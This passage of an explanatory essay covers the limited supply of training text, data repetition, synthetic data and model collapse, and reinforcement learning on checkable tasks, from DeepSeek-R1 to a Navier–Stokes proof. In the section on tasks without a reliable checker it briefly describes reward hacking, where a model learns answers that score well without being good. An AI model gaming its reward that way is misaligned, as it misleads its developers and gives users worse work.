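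The reply also weakens Lee's case, because the text did not come from a company's own users. Having ten times as many customers gave a firm no better access to Wikipedia.

But turning the web into a dataset took expert labour, though this cost much less than the chips. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text and had to remove duplicates and pages that did not resemble good writing. It then added books and other sources it considered better, and showed the model some of them two or three times.

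The reply also assumes that there is always more free text to collect. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens to make the best use of its compute, about 70 times what GPT-3 had used. A developer who could afford such a run would have to find that much good text, and the owners of text that was not already free could charge for it.

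## 2022–2026: Finite text and what extra compute can do with it

If the best use of more compute requires more text, developers will eventually run short of it, because people write a limited amount. Researchers have tried to estimate when that will happen and how much more developers can gain from existing text by using extra compute.

### How much public text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people and projected when a single training run would use all of it. They revised the estimate in 2024, starting from the size of Google's index:

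| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the index | | 250 billion |
| Text on an average page | 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token | 1,750 tokens |
| Raw stock | 250 billion × 1,750 | about 440 trillion tokens |
| Text good enough to train on | 10–40% of the raw stock | 44–175 trillion |
| Allowing for useful repetition | × 3–5 | 130–875 trillion |

The researchers reached their own central estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the raw stock by combining ranges of values instead of single values. They based the share worth keeping on filtering experiments, including one in which a model performed best when trained on the top 10 percent of a web sample. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers worked, puts the final figure at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

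To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues averaged two methods. One assumed that the largest datasets, about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, would keep growing 2.4-fold a year. The other started from a forecast of training compute, C, and the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model trained on D tokens has D/20 parameters, so the rule of six gives C = 6D²/20, or D = √(20C/6). A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would therefore use about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock of text. They expected datasets to reach the size of the stock in 2028, with an 80 percent chance that this would happen between 2026 and 2032. If developers trained smaller models on more text, at five times the Chinchilla ratio, it would happen a year earlier.

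The 2022 version had predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Epoch AI gives two reasons for revising this. Other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than collections of books and papers, which made the estimated stock of good text five times larger. They had also shown that models could learn from the same text several times, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

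In late 2026 the forecast still looks reasonable. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a run a hundred times larger would happen in mid-2028. But developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, which uses little new text. Disclosed dataset sizes are also smaller than the projection implies. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens would give 58 trillion in 2026, whereas Beam was trained on 13.7 trillion distinct tokens and Trinity Large on 17 trillion. The companies with the strongest models do not publish their totals, so the largest datasets may be much bigger.

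Some people in the industry think the shortage has already arrived. Elon Musk claimed that human training data ran out in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes this, noting that developers have built almost all of these models from the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using this text would delay the shortage by only a year and a half and would violate users' privacy. Paying people to write new text would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

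The shortage is already severe in many languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content (Stan, 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. A filtered web collection in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian may contain only about 100 million tokens.

### Repeating the text

The simplest way to use more compute on a fixed collection is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure what the repeats were worth. They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

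**D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))**

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. For a collection of 100 billion tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent in fresh tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | |
| 2 | 200 billion | 197 billion | 97% |
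| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion | 91% |
| 8 | 800 billion | 659 billion | 80% |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion | 63% |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion | 36% |
| No limit | No limit | 1.6 trillion | |

In the largest test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

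Repeating text makes up for a shortage of it with much less compute than using a bigger model. A bigger model would need 3.7 times the compute to match Chinchilla with a quarter of its text. If DeepMind had instead trained Chinchilla on that quarter four times, it would have used the same compute as the original run, and by Muennighoff's formula the repeated text would have been worth 1.3 trillion fresh tokens, close to the original 1.4 trillion.

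But too much repetition makes a model worse by causing it to overfit, which means it memorises details of its training text that do not help it predict new text. Muennighoff's formula cannot describe this, because in it extra passes never do harm. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Chinchilla formula, counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and adds a penalty. In its simplest form the penalty is **P × R × N/U**, where P is a constant and N is the number of parameters. It grows with every repeat, and faster for a large model with little text.

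They tested the formulas by using each to allocate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training on 500 million distinct tokens, then training the resulting models. Perplexity is another way of stating the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
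| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, full version | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text directly by finding, for each model size, how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh one. At the Chinchilla ratio, however, the average repeated token had lost half its value after about five passes, much sooner than in Muennighoff's formula. The results may conflict less than they seem, because loss falls so slowly with more data that a small difference in loss can correspond to many tokens. Chai and Xiong's models were also small, with at most 361 million parameters in the main experiment.

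If repeats are worth half as much as fresh text after five passes, those passes multiply the stock by about three, the lower end of Villalobos and colleagues' range. The timing of repeats also matters, since Chai and Xiong found that repeating one portion many times before moving to the next led to a higher loss than spreading the repeats over the whole run.

### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

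In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get if text were fixed and compute were unlimited. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, more passes over the text and more parameters helped at first but then caused overfitting. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

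Their first remedy was stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the training text repeatedly reinforces it, so a detail that appears in one document has less lasting effect. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models kept improving. Lovelace and colleagues later found that a tenfold increase in weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 percent.

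Kim and colleagues then trained ensembles of several models on the same text, giving each model different random starting values and showing it the text in a different order. An ensemble predicts a token by averaging its models' outputs. One explanation for the benefit is that each model learns different useful patterns. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

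The researchers expressed each gain as the amount of extra text that the ordinary method would have needed to match it:

| Method | Saving in text, best model trained | Predicted saving with unlimited compute | Predicted loss with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings, tuned | 1 | 1 | 3.75 |
| Stronger weight decay | 2.09 (one model of 1.4 billion) | 2.29 | 3.43 |
| Weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 (five models of 1.4 billion) | 5.17 | 3.17 |

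The predicted savings depend on extending fitted curves to infinity, so the measured ones are more reliable. Savings were similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens of text. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but the researchers trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's gain.

In a more practical experiment, researchers continued training Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained on all 73 billion tokens.

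Compute is replacing data here, as Hwang forecast, but it takes a great deal of compute to do so. For 200 million tokens, the Chinchilla ratio gives a model of 10 million parameters, which takes 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train. Training a model of 1.4 billion parameters for eight passes takes about 1,100 times as much. Training five such models for 16 passes each, roughly what the researchers recommend for ensembles, takes about 11,000 times as much as the 10-million-parameter model. With the same 11,000-fold increase, a developer with Beam's 13.7 trillion distinct tokens would need 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than a thousand times the largest known training run.

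Even if a developer could pay for the saving, needing 3.75 times less text would delay the shortage by only a year and a half when datasets grow 2.4-fold a year. Time may also be a limit, because training steps have to happen one after another. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best settings can require too many steps to be practical under a deadline, however many GPUs are available.

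Other methods have added smaller gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on ordinary text and on copies with random words hidden. Hiding words makes it harder for the model to recognise a passage and reproduce it from memory, so it has to rely on more general patterns. When added to strong weight decay, this method gave about the same benefit as having 1.3 times as much text.

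Xu and colleagues also tested the claim in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) that text diffusion models, which fill in hidden words, learn more from repeated text than models that predict the next token. With the usual weight decay, the loss was 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for next-token prediction. With much stronger weight decay, it was 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for next-token prediction, so most of diffusion's advantage had come from comparing it with a badly tuned next-token model.

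### Rewriting text with a model

A developer can also use a language model to generate new training text, called synthetic data. The safest form is rephrasing, in which the model rewrites a real document in another style. A model trained on the same facts in different words is less likely to memorise one particular wording.

The same Stanford group tested this in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026). Kim and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each of 164,000 web documents, again about 200 million tokens, as a Wikipedia article up to 32 times. They then trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites, and tested it on web text that had not been rewritten.

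| Method, with 32 generated passages per document | Saving in text |
|---|---|
| Shuffled rewrites | 1.48 |
| All rewrites of a document joined together, followed by the original | 1.64 |
| The original, with generated reasoning inserted between its parts | 1.80 |

The gain from shuffled rewrites levelled off at around 32 per document. The gain from the longer documents showed less sign of levelling off, and was largest on long texts such as computer science papers. At 32 per document, the rewrites total about 3.7 billion tokens. Generating them took roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token.

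Developers also have to keep bad synthetic text out of the training mix. No program can mark ordinary prose right or wrong, but developers can generate text from a real document and keep the original in the mix, which limits how far the new text can drift from it. The proportions also matter, and Kim and colleagues had to search for the best share of synthetic text each time they generated more.

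Some developers now use synthetic text on a very large scale. Arcee had more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated for Trinity Large, mostly by rephrasing web pages, and trained the model on 17 trillion tokens in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish what share of the training data for their strongest models is synthetic.

### Does training on model output make models worse?

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually reflect the original data less accurately. In this process, which they call model collapse, rare things disappear from the output first, and eventually it has little variety.

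Part of the cause is chance. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare bird, and a perfect model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37 percent chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) that none of them mentions the bird. In that case, the next model has no examples from which to learn about the bird and cannot pass the information on. Real models also make mistakes, which their successors learn as fact.

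The researchers tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on similar articles from 115 to 34. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each one. They fine-tuned the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original, and repeated the process for several generations.

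When the real articles were discarded after the first round, the perplexity of later models worsened by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Keeping a random 10 percent of the real articles in each round limited the damage, and performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers do not normally throw away old data. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on a collection of children's stories. In one series, each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, and the loss rose with every generation. In the other, they added the new stories to all the earlier data, and the loss stayed the same or fell. Dataset size does not fully explain the difference, since models trained on equally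 large datasets of purely synthetic stories still got worse over generations, though more slowly.

They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. When synthetic data replaces the old data, each generation adds the same amount of error. When the data accumulates, the error added by generation i shrinks in proportion to 1/i², because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. The total then has a limit:

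| Generations | Old data replaced | Purely synthetic data, growing each time | Real and synthetic data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

This answers the strongest form of the warning, but synthetic data can still do harm even when the real data is kept. In a test with pictures of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors still grew slowly when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which a model trained on accumulated data performed worse than one trained on the real data alone. The children's stories were also a limited test of human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories.

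Neither experiment closely resembles what developers do. Shumailov and colleagues trained on unselected output from a very small model, whereas developers choose their generator, rewrite real documents and filter the results. The greater risk is synthetic text that developers unknowingly collect from the web. A blog post, The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), reports that the Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing on over a third of the pages added to the web since ChatGPT's release.

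Shumailov and colleagues expected this to favour companies that had collected their text early. Common Crawl weakens that advantage, because anyone can still download its older archives. But those archives contain no human writing about recent events, so new text known to come from people should become more valuable. That supports Lee's view that a large user base is an asset, at least for a company that is allowed to train on what its users write.

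### New information and better use of the old

Some of the savings in text come from repetition, weight decay and ensembles, which help a model learn more from the existing collection without adding information about the world.

Synthetic text can work in the same way. In 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The second model did better than the first, even though the first had been trained only on those original tokens. The researchers suggest that the second model in effect combines what the first one learned with what it learns itself, as an ensemble would.

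Rewriting with a stronger model is different, because the generator can add things it learned elsewhere. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as much text as the students in the rephrasing experiment had. When Llama explains how one part of a document leads to the next, it can draw on that training. Some of the 1.80-fold saving may therefore come from text that Meta had already collected. Kim and colleagues argue that this is not the whole explanation and expect the method to work with a generator trained on the same data as the student, but they lacked the resources to test it at a useful scale.

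The distinction matters most to the developers with the best models. A smaller company with access and permission can learn from a stronger company's model, and so benefit from text it never collected. A frontier developer has no stronger model to learn from. It can use its own model to reorganise what people have written, but a rewritten physics textbook will not contain the result of an experiment that nobody has done. New facts have to come from people, measurements, or a procedure that can test an answer, such as a program that runs a model's code to check whether it works.

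## 2024–2026: Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check

A program can check answers to many problems in mathematics and code without being able to solve them. From 2024, developers used such programs to train language models on the models' own attempts. The model writes many attempts at a problem, the program checks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. AlphaZero had learned from the results of its own games in much the same way.

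Training a model by imitation to solve problems requires worked solutions, usually from people or a stronger model. This kind of reinforcement learning requires only the problems, a way to check the answers, and enough compute to generate the attempts.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learns

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of the method in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which repeats these steps:

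1. The model writes a group of attempts at one question. Each contains some reasoning and a final answer. DeepSeek used groups of 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, r. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. In programming, it runs the code against a set of tests. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for separating its reasoning from its answer.
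3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the attempt's advantage: **A = (r − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group**.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

For a group of 16, leaving out the reward for format, the advantages are:

| Correct attempts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
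|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |

A rare success on a hard question has a large effect on the model, as does a rare failure on an easy one. If every attempt at a question gets the same score, the model learns nothing from it.

Training then adjusts the network to increase the following quantity, averaged over the group:

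**min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D**

Here ρ is the probability that the network now gives to an attempt, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt. A correct attempt with an advantage of 1.73 contributes 1.73 at first, when ρ is 1. If training makes the attempt 10 percent more likely, it contributes 1.90. The clip function limits ρ to a set range. With ε at 0.2, the contribution stops growing at 2.08, so making this attempt even more likely brings no further gain. The penalty D measures how far the network has moved from an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek gave D a very small weight (β = 0.001) and replaced the copy every 400 steps.

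An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, to predict the reward from a partly written answer. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and compute. Guo and colleagues add that PPO's predictions are unreliable for long answers, because the model may later notice a mistake and change its approach.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been through pretraining. The model had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active for each token, and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The researchers showed it no worked solutions during reinforcement learning and called the result R1-Zero.

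In 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor. Its answers grew much longer, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

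*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this training at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 percent of the compute used for pretraining. A fairly small amount of compute had replaced the worked solutions.

People still supplied the problems and their answers. DeepSeek's collection for its reasoning models included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek had also trained the base model on a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say this let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in the base model's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from those models.

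### Models that set their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human problems as well. One language model both proposes programming puzzles and solves them, and the programming language Python supplies the correct answers. Suppose the model proposes a program that doubles a number and adds 3, with 5 as the input. Python runs it and gets 13. This can become three kinds of puzzle:

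- Given the program and the input 5, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output 13, find an input that produces it.
- Given a description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, write a program that also works on hidden pairs.

The model earns a reward for proposing puzzles of useful difficulty. The reward is 1 − s, where s is the model's success rate at solving the puzzle, or 0 when s is 0 or 1. A puzzle solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved seven times earns 0.125. This steers the model away from puzzles that would teach it nothing under GRPO, and the puzzles get harder as the model improves.

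Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single trivial program, which returns whatever the user enters. They tested the trained models on ordinary programming and mathematics problems:

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Outside problems used in reinforcement learning | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, before training | | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
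| CodeR1, trained on programming | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on mathematics | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The models in the table started from different versions of Qwen2.5, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the puzzles. But a 15-point gain in mathematics from training on programming puzzles is impressive.

The "zero data" in the paper's full title refers only to this stage of training, since Qwen had already learned from an enormous amount of text. Results also depended heavily on the starting model. The method raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model by 13.2 points, but that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by only 3.2.

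Researchers have since divided the work among more roles. *CPMobius* (2026) pairs a coach with a player, and *J-Zero* (2026) combines a challenger, a solver and a judge. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to long tasks whose parts a program can check separately. Most self-play with language models is still limited to code and mathematics, according to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026).

### How results grow with compute

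Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the collection several times, and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. Its success rate, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)**

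C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For their best recipe, B was about 2 in one set of experiments, which gives:

| Compute, as a multiple of M | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
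| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98% |

Doubling the compute therefore helps a lot in the middle of the curve and hardly at all at the end. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

The ceiling depended on the training method. Developers usually generate attempts with one program and update the network with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities. Using 32-bit numbers in the last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

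Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so researchers who can only afford short runs can end up choosing the wrong method. The longest run would cost $500,000 and the whole study about $2 million at about $5 per chip-hour, a typical reserved price for a similar chip in late 2026.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the flat end of the S-curve usually lies beyond researchers' compute budgets. It compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both laws fitted the measurements almost perfectly, and in mathematics both gave reliable predictions up to about twice the compute used in those measurements. Predictions for coding and planning were more erratic.

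The simpler law must eventually fail, because no model can score above 100 percent. But a developer partway along the curve can't easily tell how close the ceiling is. Developers can extrapolate much further in pretraining, as DeepMind showed with Chinchilla.

Companies have increased their reinforcement learning compute anyway. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for its o3 model as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Beam used more chip-hours for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

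### Little information per attempt

Critics can object that this is a wasteful way to learn. In pretraining, the text supplies a correct answer for every token. Late in its training, R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per attempt and get a single mark for correctness. That mark carries one bit of information if the model succeeds half the time, and 0.08 bits on average if it succeeds once in 100 attempts. A group of 16 full-length attempts contains about a million tokens and yields at most 16 bits about which were right.

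R1-Zero's results suggest that these few bits are unusually useful. The reinforcement learning stage took less than 4% of the pretraining compute and raised the AIME score by 62 points. The bits concern the model's own mistakes on the task the developer wants it to learn, whereas much of what a model learns from web text has no bearing on mathematics.

Developers can also avoid some of the waste. Khatri and colleagues raised their model's performance ceiling by leaving out groups of attempts that all got the same score, and by dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90 percent of the time.

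The objection is stronger for long tasks. If an agent works for a week before a program can score the result, the developer pays for a week of inference to get one score. Scoring parts of the task separately helps, but someone has to find parts that a program can check.

### Thinking longer

A model can also use more compute when it answers a question. R1-Zero learned to do this by writing longer answers. The researchers raised its AIME score further, from 77.9 to 86.7 percent, by having it answer each question 16 times and taking the most common answer.

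Repeated attempts help most when a program can check the answers. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 300. Without a checker, a correct answer would be hard to pick out from hundreds of wrong ones.

Pretraining uses compute once, while thinking uses it for every question. Pretraining R1-Zero's base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six. An answer of 65,536 tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, at two operations per active parameter per token. The developer could produce about 680 million answers of that length before they used as much compute as pretraining. A popular product could reach that number, but a user with one very hard problem can have the model think at great length with much less compute than it takes to train a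 new model.

### From FrontierMath to Navier–Stokes

Mathematics has difficult problems whose answers can be checked reliably. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems. The hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level questions. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, and Epoch AI's software checks the answer.

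In July 2025, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported that most leading models scored zero on Tier 4. Fourteen months later, one model solved nearly all of it:

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Original | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% |
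| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

The scores for the last three models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The jump in the middle of the table is partly due to corrections to the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI fixed 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That left 41 private problems, so a score of 97.6 percent means 40 were solved.

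OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 percent of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25 percent of the others. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's abilities to advances in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the rise does not measure the effect of either alone.

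Epoch AI has since moved on to unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's large collection. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent.

OpenAI used far more compute on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model proved that this can happen, 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, they would have worked 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for one agent working continuously. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the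 proof in Lean and check it.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. At GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million, those tokens would cost $6.5 million, more than 20,000 times the budget for an Erdős problem. Few university departments could pay that much for one theorem. The programmer Simon Willison calculated a cost of $15 million for all the problems OpenAI attempted in this effort. OpenAI's executives said that the solution had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

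OpenAI's staff guided the search. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the question. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used software to pass the best ideas from one group to another.

The agents could read earlier mathematics in a stored copy of the internet. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to make such equations break down by using an outside force. Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge used this approach and AI models to solve a version of the frictionless problem in August. OpenAI began after hearing rumours of their work. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before publication, but that it can't rule out that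 anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

### Does the training add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning may only make a model more reliable at things it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that base models could already produce the reasoning seen in their trained versions, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on.

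Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves A 95 percent of the time and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 26 to 47.5 percent. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

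The same researchers found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, does add new kinds of reasoning. Guo and colleagues partly agree, writing that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can bring out the great potential pretrained models already have. The difference between Qwen and Llama in Zhao and colleagues' tests also suggests that the base model limits the gains.

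Others reply that longer or better-organised training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Khatri and colleagues describe an experiment called ProRL, in which 16,000 GPU-hours of training on varied tasks led a small model to solutions its base model had not found. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that presenting tasks in a suitable order can also achieve this.

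The distinction matters less for long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 98 percent per step, it will succeed 36 percent of the time. The base model could already perform every step, but it would almost never have found the proof.

The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore compatible with both views. Nobody had written the proof before, although its individual steps may have resembled mathematics that people had written. This training seems able to lead to new results while still depending heavily on what the model learned from human text.

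### Tasks without a reliable checker

R1-Zero was much weaker outside mathematics, science and code. Its reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To produce R1, DeepSeek added training examples that people had helped write and check, then trained the model on general requests as well.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
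| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| Quality of general answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

Simple rules cannot grade answers to general questions, so DeepSeek trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers is better. It trained this network on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another DeepSeek model. A model trained too long with such rewards learns to produce answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

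OpenAI's scores suggest that the gap persisted in 2026. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose by 14.6 points on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 21.5 points on ExploitBench, where a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. It rose by only 2.9 points on a test of professional health questions that another model grades, and 2.6 points on OpenAI's internal design tasks. This evidence is weak because the tests differ in difficulty.

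Some researchers are trying to train models without a checker. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing and describes other methods that reward a model based on the probability it assigns to a reference answer. It also warns that training on unfiltered output risks model collapse.

Better checkers may help more. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because they were too difficult to check. The proof assistant Lean can now check them if a person or another model first translates them into Lean's language. Essays and business plans have no obvious equivalent.

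### The cost of tasks

Each field needs its own tasks and checkers, which developers together call environments. A programming environment might contain software with a bug, a description of the bug, and tests that pass only when the model has fixed it.

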